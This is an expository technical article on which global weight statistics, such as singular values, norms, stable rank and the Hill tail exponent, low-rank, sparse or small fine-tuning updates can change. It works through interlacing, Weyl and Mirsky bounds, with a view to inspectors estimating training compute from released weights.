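# What low-rank and sparse weight updates can and cannot change in a model's global statistics

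## Weight statistics, what they may say about training, and the kinds of update

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers arranged in a few hundred rectangular tables called weight matrices. Developers set these numbers in two stages. Pretraining, usually the much longer and more expensive stage, adjusts all of them over billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Fine-tuning then adjusts them again, usually far less, so that the model follows instructions or works well in a specialized field.

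Suppose an inspector receives only the finished weights, with no training logs or earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training), and the developer may have fine-tuned the model since pretraining. The inspector can compute global statistics, such as how large each matrix is, how unevenly it stretches its inputs, and whether the model has the few extreme weights and activations that emerge in pretraining. If light fine-tuning cannot change these statistics much, they might be evidence of how much training took place. To use them this way, the inspector needs to know which statistics a light update could have changed, and by how much.

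Some regulations use the amount of training as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The standard estimate of this count is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. An inspector can count N but not D, and N alone is a poor guide to compute. In the table of open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens took about 20 times as much compute as one with 3 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens.

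### Singular values and norms

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Its singular value decomposition is W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, which together are called the spectrum. W sends the i-th input direction to the i-th output direction, scaled by σᵢ.

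The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and the input (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. Because the two inputs are perpendicular and the two outputs are too, these factors are the matrix's singular values, √45 and √5.

The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 6.71. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. The squared singular values add up to the same total, 45 + 5 = 50. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, 50/45 ≈ 1.11. It is close to 1 because the largest singular value contributes 45 of the 50. The ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero singular value, is 2.

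A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in language models, has 4,096 singular values. Most form the bulk, and a few may be much larger. If the entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation 0.02, as they might be before training, the Frobenius norm is about 82, the spectral norm about 2.56 and the stable rank about 1,024. Training that strengthens a few directions much more than the rest lowers the stable rank. Doubling every weight doubles both norms but leaves the stable rank unchanged, so it helps to consider the overall scale of the singular values separately from their relative sizes.

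### The tail exponent

In many trained matrices the large singular values do not stop at a clear edge but thin out gradually. The usual description uses the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values, and fits a power law to the largest of them: the density of eigenvalues falls off as λ^(−α). The slope α is the tail exponent. A small α means a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far above the rest. The Hill estimator computes it as

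α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_ref),

where the sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues and λ_ref is the next one below them.

Say the five largest eigenvalues are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. With k = 4 the reference is 1, the logarithms add up to 3.99, and α is 2.00. If the top eigenvalue doubles to 12, α falls to 1.85. But if the analyst keeps the original numbers and picks k = 3, with 1.5 as the reference, α comes out at 2.27. The choice of cutoff has moved the result more than doubling the largest eigenvalue did. (Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes nothing, since only ratios enter.)

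Real fits have the same weakness. In *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a formula of the same form on small translation models and picked the cutoff for each matrix with a statistical test. Their exponents were mostly between 2 and 4. When they fixed the cutoff at 0.1 for every matrix, the exponents shifted to 1.8 to 2.6. Two values of α are comparable only if the same cutoff rule produced both.

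### Why spectra might carry information about training

If W is a large random matrix with N rows and M columns (N ≥ M), and its entries are independent with variance v, then the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and lie between v(1 − 1/√Q)² and v(1 + 1/√Q)², where Q = N/M. For a square matrix, the interval is 0 to 4v. Training usually starts from random weights, so eigenvalues well outside the interval are a sign that training has put structure into the matrix.

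Martin and Mahoney (2019) built a theory on this baseline in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*. They claim that training itself provides some regularisation, which is anything that keeps a network from merely fitting noise, and that the result is visible in the spectrum. They retrained LeNet5, a small image classifier from 1998, and found that one layer had a bulk that fitted the random law up to an eigenvalue of about 3.5, plus a few spikes between 5 and 25. They found no good random fit for AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, where a power law fitted better.

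Martin and Mahoney arranged such cases into "5+1" phases: random-like, bleeding-out (a little mass leaks past the edge), bulk plus spikes, bulk decay, heavy-tailed and, as the extra one, rank collapse. The phases rank matrices by how much structure they have, not by how long they were trained. For example, Martin and Mahoney moved a small version of AlexNet from random-like to heavy-tailed by cutting the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, from 500 to 2.

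The theory also links the exponent α to model quality. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, examined more than 50 pretrained image classifiers. They averaged α over the layers, weighted by the logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue, and found that this average closely tracked reported test accuracy within series of related architectures. This is useful for choosing between models, but it gives the inspector only indirect evidence about compute, because better data or a better design can raise accuracy with no extra compute.

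### Spectra over the course of transformer training

Nearly all language models today are transformers, which combine attention layers that move information between tokens with MLP layers that process each token separately. The most direct evidence on how transformers' spectra depend on training length comes from Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*. They pretrained one-billion-weight models of the open OLMo 2 design on 20 to 400 billion tokens, and added a released checkpoint trained on 4 trillion. Each of their own runs completed its learning-rate schedule, so the comparison is between finished models, which is what an inspector would have.

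The statistics change with the training budget but are a poor gauge of it. Frobenius and spectral norms rose to a peak at around 100 billion tokens and then declined, so the same norm can occur in a short run or a long one. A power-law tail was already forming at 20 billion tokens, but the power law fitted worse as training went on. In the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), the spectra developed outliers and several narrow peaks from 100 billion tokens onward, which neither the random law nor a power law describes. Those peaks may be the most promising trace of long training in these data, but nobody has yet used them to measure training length, and all the models belong to one family.

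Other measurements also show statistics reversing direction during training. In the largest translation model of He and colleagues, with 19 million weights, α for one attention matrix was 9.92 after the first pass through the data, 2.44 after the fiftieth and 3.13 after the two-hundredth. It must also have passed 3.13 while falling from 9.92. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) followed an MLP layer through the training of the Pythia models, a suite with public intermediate checkpoints, and found that the singular values grew unequally and later contracted. The pattern was similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

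The shape of the spectrum may also settle too early to be of much use. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each singular value by the sum of them all, which removes overall size, and tracked the resulting list in GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models of up to 2 billion weights. In the smallest model, the list's change per step peaked at about 10⁻² and dropped to about 10⁻⁴ after roughly 1,000 steps, just as the rapid early fall in the loss (the prediction error) ended. The weights kept changing long afterwards. For a one-layer transformer, they prove that the list's change per step eventually stays below a bound proportional to the learning rate divided by the norm of the matrix. Roughly, a step of fixed size changes the relative sizes of the singular values less in a larger matrix. The proof assumes, among other things, that the weight norms keep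 growing.

If the same holds for large models, spectral shape would distinguish a barely trained model from a trained one but would do little to distinguish a model trained on one trillion tokens from one trained on ten trillion. This is in some tension with the narrow peaks that Borodin and colleagues saw appearing late in training. The similarity measure probably explains part of the discrepancy. The stability result rests partly on the cosine similarity between spectra at different times, which tends to be high for two sorted lists of positive numbers even when their details differ. Small changes per step can also add up over a long run.

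Models with different histories can also have similar weight statistics. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared pretrained models of one architecture family that differed in size, language and training text. Once normalised within each model, the Frobenius norm and the effective rank (an entropy-based count of the directions that matter) followed similar trends from layer to layer.

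### Attempts to read the amount of training from weights

Some researchers have tried to infer training progress directly from the weights of very small networks. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) tracked training in networks as small as one hidden layer of ten units. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) measured how well a network's weights predict the number of passes it has made through the data. The score is R², where 100% is perfect prediction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

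| Networks | What varied between them | R², simple weight statistics | R², learned summary of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights | random seed only | 96% | 97% |
| 100 weights | seed, learning rate, initialisation, activation function | 16% | 17% |
| 4,970 weights, four image datasets | training settings, with a fixed seed | 30–38% | 50–53% |

The drop from 96% to 16% is the most important result for an inspector. When the training recipe was fixed, simple statistics (the mean, variance and quantiles of each layer's weights, not its spectrum) were nearly enough to determine the training time. They lost most of that predictive power when the recipe varied, which is the case an inspector faces without knowing the developer's learning rate and initialisation. It is also an open question whether results from networks this tiny apply to large models at all.

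*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower success with real language models. It estimates how often particular tokens appeared in the training data of four open models. Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and training moves the rows of frequent tokens further from their starting values. Some rows are only padding and correspond to no token, so they provide a baseline for zero frequency. In Qwen3.8-27B, their typical norm is 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The team then estimated the frequencies of ordinary tokens from public text, plotted norm against frequency, and placed 256 single-byte tokens on the curve.

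The method worked very well for telling whether a token had been seen in training. In all four models, exactly the same 13 byte tokens had norms far below those of trained tokens, and those are the 13 bytes that cannot occur in valid text. The method was less accurate for frequency. The estimate from the weights agreed with the estimate from text to within a factor of 4 for Qwen3.8-27B and about 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, but it was too low by a factor of 50 to 60 in the other two models, where the norm stops rising with frequency and starts to fall. The calibration also gives only a token's share of the training text. To convert shares into counts for Qwen3.8, the paper had to use the 36 trillion tokens disclosed for an earlier generation.

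It is therefore a hypothesis that a model's spectra, norms and outliers can reveal its total training tokens or compute. Recognising that two models share an ancestor is a different task, because the inspector has a second set of weights to compare. It is still worth working out whether fine-tuning could disturb such evidence before that hypothesis is settled, and the answer depends largely on the kind of update the developer made.

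### Low rank, few parameters, few changed weights

Write Δ for the update, the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix W before it. Developers restrict Δ in several ways, mostly to save memory. The best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with

W + c·BA,

where c is a fixed scale. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096. Together they hold 131,072 trainable numbers against 16,777,216 in W, or 0.8%. Usually B starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged. After training, the developer can add c·BA into W and ship a single ordinary matrix, and an inspector without the original W sees no separate adapter.

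LoRA limits the rank of Δ. The product BA is a sum of at most 16 rank-one matrices, each a column times a row, and an interlacing theorem implies that this limits how the sorted singular values can move. LoRA does not limit the size of Δ, because a single rank-one matrix with a large enough scale can make the spectral norm arbitrarily large. BA also generally changes all 16.8 million weights.

Limiting the number of free parameters does not necessarily limit the rank of the update. For example, multiplying W by 1 + t uses one parameter, but it changes every nonzero singular value, and the update has the same rank as W. The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning is the smallest number of parameters that reaches a set share (usually 90%) of full performance, and it does not by itself determine the rank of Δ.

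A sparse update leaves most entries of W unchanged, but its rank can be low or full. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adding a nonzero constant to each diagonal entry changes only 0.02% of the entries, yet the update has full rank. The same number of changes along a single row gives an update of rank 1.

| Update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix W | Rank of Δ | Free parameters | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
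| LoRA at rank 16 | at most 16 | 131,072 | generally all |
| Multiply W by 1 + t | same as W | 1 | all nonzero ones |
| Add a separate number to each diagonal entry | up to 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Change one row | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Full fine-tuning | up to 4,096 | 16,777,216 | up to all |

A spectrum can stay nearly the same without any of these restrictions. Borodin and colleagues also continued pretraining their models on another 10 to 50 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions or general text, with every weight trainable. The spectra hardly changed. The adapted models performed just as well after the team restored their original singular values, so the adaptation was mainly in the singular vectors.

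Low rank does not explain this. In the one-billion-weight models the updates had high rank, and removing the smallest 30% of an update's singular values lowered the score on a mathematics test by about a tenth. A more likely reason is that the updates were small compared with W, since the learning rate in this stage started at its final pretraining value and fell to zero.

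## What the rank of an update limits

An update can leave the spectrum stable without being low-rank. But if Δ has rank at most r, a theorem limits how far the sorted singular values can move, whatever W is and however large the entries of Δ are.

### Interlacing

Write σ_i(W) for the i-th largest singular value of W, and n for the number of singular values, which is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. If Δ has rank at most r, then for every i

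σ_{i+r}(W) ≤ σ_i(W + Δ) ≤ σ_{i−r}(W),

where σ_j counts as infinite if j is below 1 and as zero if j is above n. With a rank-16 update, for example, the 100th largest singular value after fine-tuning lies between the 116th and the 84th largest before it. Barbarino and Noferini (2020), in *The limit empirical spectral distribution of Gaussian monic complex matrix polynomials*, state the theorem for square matrices, and it holds for rectangular ones too.

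A rank-one update to a matrix with singular values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 can change them to 1000, 5, 4, 3, 2 or to 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It cannot change them to 6, 6, 3, 2, 1, because the second-largest value after the update cannot exceed the largest value before it, which is 5.

The short proof uses a description of singular values from the preliminaries of *Around the circular law* (Bordenave and Chafaï, 2011). Each i-dimensional space of inputs has a minimum factor by which the matrix stretches the unit vectors in it, and σ_i is the largest of these minimums over all such spaces. So to prove that σ_i is at least some number, it is enough to find one i-dimensional space in which the matrix stretches every unit vector by at least that number.

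W stretches every unit vector in the span of its top i + r input directions by at least σ_{i+r}(W). Since Δ has rank at most r, there is a subspace of that span, with at least i dimensions, on which Δ is zero. On that subspace, W + Δ acts exactly as W does, so it also stretches every unit vector by at least σ_{i+r}(W), which gives the left-hand inequality. The right-hand inequality follows from the same argument with W and W + Δ swapped, because W equals W + Δ plus −Δ, which also has rank at most r. Both inequalities hold whatever the size of Δ, because the argument uses only its rank.

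### The share of singular values that can cross a threshold

If m of the n singular values of W lie above a threshold t, then σ_{m+1}(W) is at most t. By interlacing, σ_{m+1+r}(W + Δ) is also at most t for any rank-r update Δ, so at most m + r singular values lie above t after the update. The same argument with W and W + Δ swapped shows that at least m − r do. The share of singular values above any threshold therefore changes by at most r/n. Bordenave and Chafaï derive this bound for square matrices, and *Asymptotic Freeness for Rectangular Random Matrices and Large Deviations* (2015) has the rectangular version.

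The table below gives the limits for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. The last column applies them to the untrained random matrix, whose entries have standard deviation 0.02 and whose median singular value is about 1.03.

| Rank of Δ | Largest change in the share above any threshold (percentage points) | Largest change in the median of the random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 1.56 | 3.3% |
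| 256 | 6.25 | 13% |

At rank 16 the bulk is practically fixed. At rank 256 the guarantee is loose, and for full fine-tuning, where r can equal n, it places no limit on the bulk. Ranks can also add up across updates, so if a developer trains ten rank-16 adapters one after another and merges each into the weights, the total update can have rank 160. An inspector cannot determine r from the finished matrix alone and would need some other reason to believe that the developer used only a small adapter.

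The bound is much weaker for matrices with few singular values. A common design splits the query matrix of a 4096-wide model into 32 attention heads with 128 rows each. One head's slice has only 128 singular values, but the matching slice of a rank-16 adapter can still have rank 16, so up to 12.5% of the head's singular values can cross a threshold. At rank 128 or higher, the bound sets no limit. This is a problem for the inspector because Borodin and colleagues saw outliers and narrow peaks appear in the attention heads after long training.

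Interlacing also limits how many places a singular value can shift in the sorted list, so the size of the change it allows depends on the spacing between values. A shift of 16 places hardly changes the value where singular values lie close together, as in the middle of a random bulk, but a shift of one place can change it a lot where the list has a gap.

Bordenave and Chafaï extend the bound from shares to averages. A rank-r update changes the average of a function f(σ) over all the singular values of a matrix by at most r/n times the total variation of f. The total variation is the total amount by which f rises and falls. If f(σ) is σ capped at 2.56, the total variation is 2.56, and a rank-16 update can move the average by at most 0.01. The function σ² is unbounded, so the bound doesn't limit its average (the squared Frobenius norm divided by n). It doesn't limit the average of ln σ either,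 since setting one singular value to zero sends that average to minus infinity.

None of this applies to the eigenvalues of W itself, as opposed to those of WᵀW. Bordenave and Chafaï use an n × n matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All its eigenvalues are zero, and all but one of its singular values are 1. Changing the bottom-left entry to a small number κ is a rank-one update. It moves one singular value from 0 to κ, but it moves every eigenvalue to a distance κ^(1/n) from zero. With n = 4096 and κ = 0.001, that distance is 0.998. A tiny rank-one update could therefore completely change a statistic based on W's eigenvalues.

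### Norms and the largest singular values

Interlacing puts no upper limit on the r largest singular values. For example, adding a rank-one update with singular value 10 to the random matrix, aligned with its top input and output directions, raises the spectral norm from 2.56 to 12.56. The Frobenius norm rises only from 81.9 to 82.8, because the other 4,095 singular values account for most of the sum of squares. The stable rank therefore drops from 1,024 to 43.5.

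A much stronger added direction would also change the Frobenius norm. Doubling the norm this way would require a strength of about 139, or 54 times the original spectral norm. A low-rank update can be that strong, but in practice the size of the update limits the change, through bounds such as Weyl's inequality, which *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, 2013) restates and refines.

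The Eckart–Young theorem limits how far a rank-r update can lower the spectral and Frobenius norms of W. In both norms, the rank-r matrix closest to W keeps W's r largest singular values, with their directions, and drops the rest. Subtracting this matrix from W removes those r singular values and leaves the others unchanged, and no other rank-r update lowers either norm further. After a rank-r update, the spectral norm is therefore at least σ_{r+1}(W), and the squared Frobenius norm is at least the sum of σ_i(W)² over all i > r.

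The size of this effect depends on how W's singular values are distributed. In the random matrix, the 16 largest singular values are hardly larger than the next ones, so removing them lowers the spectral norm only from 2.56 to about 2.50 and the Frobenius norm by under 1%. In a heavy-tailed matrix, removing the 16 largest can halve the spectral norm.

### The tail exponent

The tail exponent α describes the large eigenvalues of WᵀW. A low-rank update can change these eigenvalues freely, but the usual estimate of α averages over so many of them that a few changes have little effect on it.

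*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes α with the Hill formula on the largest half of the eigenvalues (k = n/2). In the weight spectra it plots from Llama-3.1 and its post-trained version, Tulu-3, α is about 2.85. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cutoff and finds heavier tails in attention query and key matrices than in MLP matrices, so α values are best compared between matrices of the same type.

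As an illustration, take an idealised matrix whose eigenvalues follow a power law exactly (a Pareto distribution). Let n = 4096 and α = 2.85, and set the smallest eigenvalue to 1. The share of eigenvalues above λ is then λ^(−1.85), so the i-th largest is

λ_i = (4096/i)^(1/1.85).

With k = 2048, the reference λ_ref is the 2,049th eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue is 61.7 times as big. The logarithms in the Hill formula add up to 1,105.0, which gives α = 1 + 2048/1105.0 = 2.853. (The small excess over 2.85 comes from using a finite list.)

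Now let a rank-16 update raise the 16 smallest eigenvalues to the level of the largest. Three things happen to the sum:

- Each new eigenvalue contributes ln 61.7 = 4.12, or 65.9 for all 16.
- The newcomers push 16 old eigenvalues below the cutoff. These were close to λ_ref, so the loss is only 0.04.
- The reference is now the old 2,033rd eigenvalue, which is 0.42% larger. That takes 0.0042 off each of 2,048 logarithms, or 8.7 in total.

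The new sum is 1,162.2 and α falls to 2.762. Leaving out the shift in λ_ref would give an α of 2.749, so the correction is small but not negligible. Either way, α drops by only about 0.1, even though 16 directions are now as strong as the strongest one was before. The update Δ is also fairly large, with a Frobenius norm about 36% of that of W.

Other rank-limited changes to the same matrix affect the statistics very differently:

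| Change to the idealised matrix | Median singular value | α | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.206 | 2.85 | 93.6 | 9.47 | 98 |
| Raise the 16 smallest singular values to the largest | 1.209 | 2.76 | 100.9 | 9.47 | 114 |
| Remove the 16 largest | 1.204 | 2.92 | 90.6 | 4.40 | 423 |
| Raise the smallest to ten times the largest | 1.206 | 2.84 | 133.2 | 94.7 | 2.0 |

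In the last row, the most extreme case, a single direction multiplies the spectral norm by ten and reduces the stable rank from 98 to 2, while α changes by about 0.01.

The rank of an update does not impose any lower bound on α above 1, since the added eigenvalues can be arbitrarily large. But the estimate of α depends on their logarithms, so it falls very slowly as they grow. To bring α down to 2.00 with 16 directions, each added eigenvalue would have to be about 10²⁴ times the largest original one. Adding more directions is far more effective than making them stronger. If 64 eigenvalues rise to the level of the largest, α falls to 2.54, and with 256 it falls to 2.02.

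This stability depends on the cutoff. If the inspector fits only the 100 largest eigenvalues of the same matrix, the same 16 additions lower the estimate from 2.89 to 2.21. The new eigenvalues make up 16% of the sample when k = 100, compared with under 1% when k = 2048. An estimate from the far tail may describe the tail better, but a small adapter can change that estimate much more. If a procedure chooses the cutoff separately for each matrix, the update can change the cutoff too.

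Real spectra may not have a power-law tail. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied the Hill estimator to several image classifiers and found no such tail in most of the singular-value distributions it examined. Where the power law fails, α depends on the range of eigenvalues in the fit, so it is better read as a summary of the spectrum's shape than as a property of its tail. The formula can still be calculated, and 16 extra eigenvalues still have little effect when k is large, but the exact numbers above assume an ideal power law.

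### When an added direction stands out

A rank-r update can push at most r singular values out of the bulk. If an added direction is weak enough, its singular value stays within the bulk and the largest singular value does not move.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out where the line falls for large random matrices. Take a square matrix W with independent normal entries, scaled so that its singular values fill the interval from 0 to 2. Add one direction of strength θ, chosen independently of W. As the matrix grows, the largest singular value of W + Δ approaches

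θ + 1/θ if θ > 1, and 2 otherwise.

W scales a typical input's length by a factor of about 1, and the inputs it stretches most by a factor of about 2. Intuitively, an added direction has to be stronger than the typical factor before it can produce a singular value above the bulk.

For the untrained random matrix used above, one unit on this scale is 1.28. An added direction of strength 1.2 is below the threshold, so the spectral norm stays at about 2.56. A direction of strength 2.56 has θ = 2 and raises the spectral norm to 2.5 units, or 3.20.

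The same threshold applies to the singular vectors. Above it, the squared cosine between the updated matrix's top input singular vector and the added direction approaches 1 − 1/θ², which is 0.75 at θ = 2. The squared cosine approaches zero below the threshold, so the top singular vector can't be used to detect the added direction. LoRA-tuned models sometimes have new, high-ranking singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones, which researchers call intruder dimensions.

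An absorbed direction can still have a large effect on the model. When θ is just below 1, the update stretches an input along the added direction almost as much as W stretches a typical input. An unchanged spectrum is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning did little.

The strength an added direction needs to stand out from the bulk depends on the density of singular values near the bulk's upper edge. This threshold is above zero when the density falls gradually to zero at the edge, as it does in a random matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also treat random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, and find that an added direction of any strength stands out.

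Two assumptions limit how well this carries over to language models. Real updates depend on W, because the gradients that produce them pass through the existing weights. If Δ lines up with W's top input and output directions, the strengths add and there is no threshold to cross. Trained matrices also tend to have large singular values outside the bulk already. An update can therefore add a singular value that lies above the bulk but well below the existing outliers, and someone who checks only the spectral norm would miss it.

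### Which statistics rank protects

The limits below follow from the update's rank alone, so they hold for an update of any size. The numerical examples use the idealised matrix with n = 4096 and updates of rank 16, unless an entry states another rank.

| Statistic | How far it can rise | How far it can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Share of singular values above a threshold | by r/n (0.39 percentage points) | by r/n |
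| Bulk quantiles, such as the median | to the old value r places higher | to the old value r places lower |
| Tail exponent α, fitted to the largest half | little when r is small: 2.85 to 2.92 if the 16 largest values go | towards 1, but very slowly: 2.85 to 2.76 if 16 values rise to the largest |
| Frobenius norm | no limit | to √(σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_n): 93.6 to 90.6 |
| Spectral norm | no limit | to σ_{r+1}: 9.47 to 4.40 |
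| Stable rank | several-fold: 98 to 423 if the 16 largest values go | almost to 1: 98 to 2.0 with one direction ten times the old largest |

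## What size, sparsity and the number of trained parameters limit

Borodin and colleagues measured updates of high rank, so interlacing cannot explain why the spectra hardly changed. Bounds based on the size of Δ can explain this because they hold at any rank.

### Size and the spectrum

Write ‖Δ‖₂ for the spectral norm of the update and ‖Δ‖_F for its Frobenius norm. Weyl's inequality states that no singular value moves by more than the spectral norm:

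|σ_i(W + Δ) − σ_i(W)| ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ for every i.

The proof uses the same description of σ_i as the proof of interlacing. Adding Δ changes the length of the output for any unit input by at most ‖Δ‖₂. The minimum stretch within any i-dimensional space of inputs therefore changes by at most ‖Δ‖₂, and so does σ_i, which is the largest of these minimums.

Mirsky's inequality limits all the shifts together:

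√( Σ (σ_i(W + Δ) − σ_i(W))² ) ≤ ‖Δ‖_F.

An update with a given Frobenius norm can change one singular value a lot or many of them a little. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives both inequalities and points out that neither depends on the structure of the perturbation, so they apply to sparse, dense, low-rank and full-rank updates.

The idealised power-law matrix from the discussion of rank has n = 4096 and a Frobenius norm of 93.6, so an update with a relative size of 0.1% has ‖Δ‖_F = 0.0936. The root-mean-square shift of the singular values is at most 0.0936/√4096, or about 0.0015. At most 60 of the 4,096 values can move by 0.012 (1% of the median) or more.

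The table shows the limits for individual statistics. The limits in the third column hold for any update of this size, including one designed to move that statistic. The last column assumes that the entries of Δ are independent random numbers, which spreads the update over all directions and gives it a spectral norm of only 0.0029.

| Statistic | Before | Limits for any Δ of relative size 0.1% | Limits if Δ has random entries |
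|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 93.6 | 93.5 to 93.7 | 93.5 to 93.7 |
| Spectral norm | 9.47 | 9.38 to 9.56 | 9.47 |
| Stable rank | 98 | 96 to 100 | 98 |
| Median singular value | 1.206 | 1.190 to 1.222 | 1.203 to 1.209 |
| α, fitted to the largest half | 2.85 | 2.77 to 2.95 | 2.82 to 2.88 |

The median is more tightly limited than Weyl's inequality alone implies, because raising it by 0.016 would also mean raising the roughly 100 singular values just above it, which would use the whole budget. α is more sensitive than the norms because its reference eigenvalue is also at the median position and appears in all 2,048 logarithms. But an update this small can't make a heavy-tailed matrix look random, or a random one look heavy-tailed.

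Both inequalities limit absolute shifts, so they allow larger relative changes in small singular values than in large ones. In the untrained random matrix, the smallest singular value is typically around 0.0003, and a shift of 0.003 would multiply it by about ten. A tiny update can therefore greatly change the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

As with rank, an inspector cannot determine the size of Δ from the finished weights alone. Ten successive updates, each 0.1% of the size of the original W, can add up to 1% if they all point in the same direction.

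### How far the leading directions can rotate

A stable spectrum doesn't imply stable singular vectors. Wedin's theorem bounds the angle θ between the top input direction before the update and the one after it:

sin θ ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ / (σ₁(W) − σ₂(W + Δ)).

The denominator is the gap between the largest and second-largest singular values. When this gap is small, even a small update can rotate the top singular direction by a large angle.

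O'Rourke and colleagues give an example with two singular values close together. Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 0.99, whose top direction is (1, 0). Adding the matrix with rows (−0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01) gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). Its singular values are still 1.01 and 0.99, but its top direction is now (1, 1)/√2, 45° away. The relative size of the update is 1.4%, and it could be arbitrarily small if the two original singular values were closer together.

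In the idealised power-law matrix, the two largest singular values are 9.47 and 7.85, and an update of relative size 0.1% can rotate the top direction by at most 3.5°. Around the 100th singular value, the gaps are only about 0.007, while the update could shift a value by 0.0936, so the theorem gives no useful limit on individual directions there. *Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Inverse Approximations under Noise* (Tran and Vishnoi, 2025) describes the same problem for symmetric matrices, where eigenvalues can change places when the gap is much smaller than the perturbation. To rule this out, the paper requires a gap of at least four times the perturbation's spectral norm.

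A version of the theorem limits how far the space spanned by the top j directions can rotate, and the only gap it depends on is the one between σ_j and σ_{j+1}. If 20 singular values are much larger than the rest, a small update can mix their directions with one another but can't rotate the space they span very far.

This fits the changes in singular vectors that Borodin and colleagues saw. It also suggests that an inspector should trust singular values more than individual singular vectors, at least in the bulk.

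Wedin's theorem gives a worst-case bound, which can be very loose for random noise. O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400 × 400 matrix of rank 2, with a largest singular value of 200 and a gap of 8, and added a random matrix of +1s and −1s. The noise has a spectral norm of about 40, far larger than the gap, so Wedin's bound is useless here, yet sin θ stayed below 0.2 in nearly all runs. But fine-tuning updates depend on W, so the worst-case bound is safer for them.

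### Sparse updates

Sparsity alone does almost nothing to limit changes in a model's global statistics. Like the diagonal update described earlier, an update Δ that changes one weight in each row and each column of a 4096 × 4096 matrix can have full rank while altering only 0.024% of the entries. If every change equals c, all 4,096 singular values of Δ equal |c|.

If c is 10, for instance, and W is the untrained random matrix with a spectral norm of 2.56, one can apply Weyl's inequality with W in the role of the perturbation. Every singular value of the sum lies within 2.56 of 10, that is, between 7.44 and 12.56. Before the update, every one of them was at most 2.56. So an update to one weight in 4,096 has moved the entire spectrum. (It would almost certainly also ruin a trained model, since each changed weight is 500 times the typical one.)

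What protects the spectrum is the size of the changes. If an update changes s entries, and none by more than c, then

‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F ≤ √s · c.

If an update changes s = 4,096 weights by at most c = 0.001 each, its Frobenius norm is at most 0.064, which is 0.08% of the random matrix's norm. By Weyl's and Mirsky's inequalities, an update this small barely changes the matrix's singular values.

The bound on how far an update can move the spectrum grows with the square root of the number of changed entries. Changing 1% of the weights instead of all of them lowers the bound by a factor of 10, the same as making every change ten times smaller. Reinforcement learning often leaves many weights unchanged, but how far such an update can move the spectrum depends at least as much on the size of the remaining changes as on their number.

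The position of the changed entries also affects how far singular values can move. Barbarino and Noferini list the standard inequality that the spectral norm is at most the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum, both taken over absolute values. With one change per row and column, both sums are at most c, so no singular value moves by more than c. If the same 4,096 changes all fall in a single row, the row sum is 4,096c and the bound rises to 64c. A row of equal changes reaches this bound. With c = 0.001, a singular value can move by at most 0.001 in the first case and 0.064 in the second, although the two updates are equally sparse and have the same Frobenius norm.

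Some statistics depend on individual weights and have even less protection. In the untrained random matrix, the largest weight is about 0.11. The kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean divided by the square of their variance, is 3, as for any normal distribution. Changing a single entry has these effects:

| New value of one entry | Largest weight | Kurtosis | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
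|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.11 | 3.0 | 2.56 | 81.92 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 2.56 | 81.93 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.9 | 2.82 | 81.94 |

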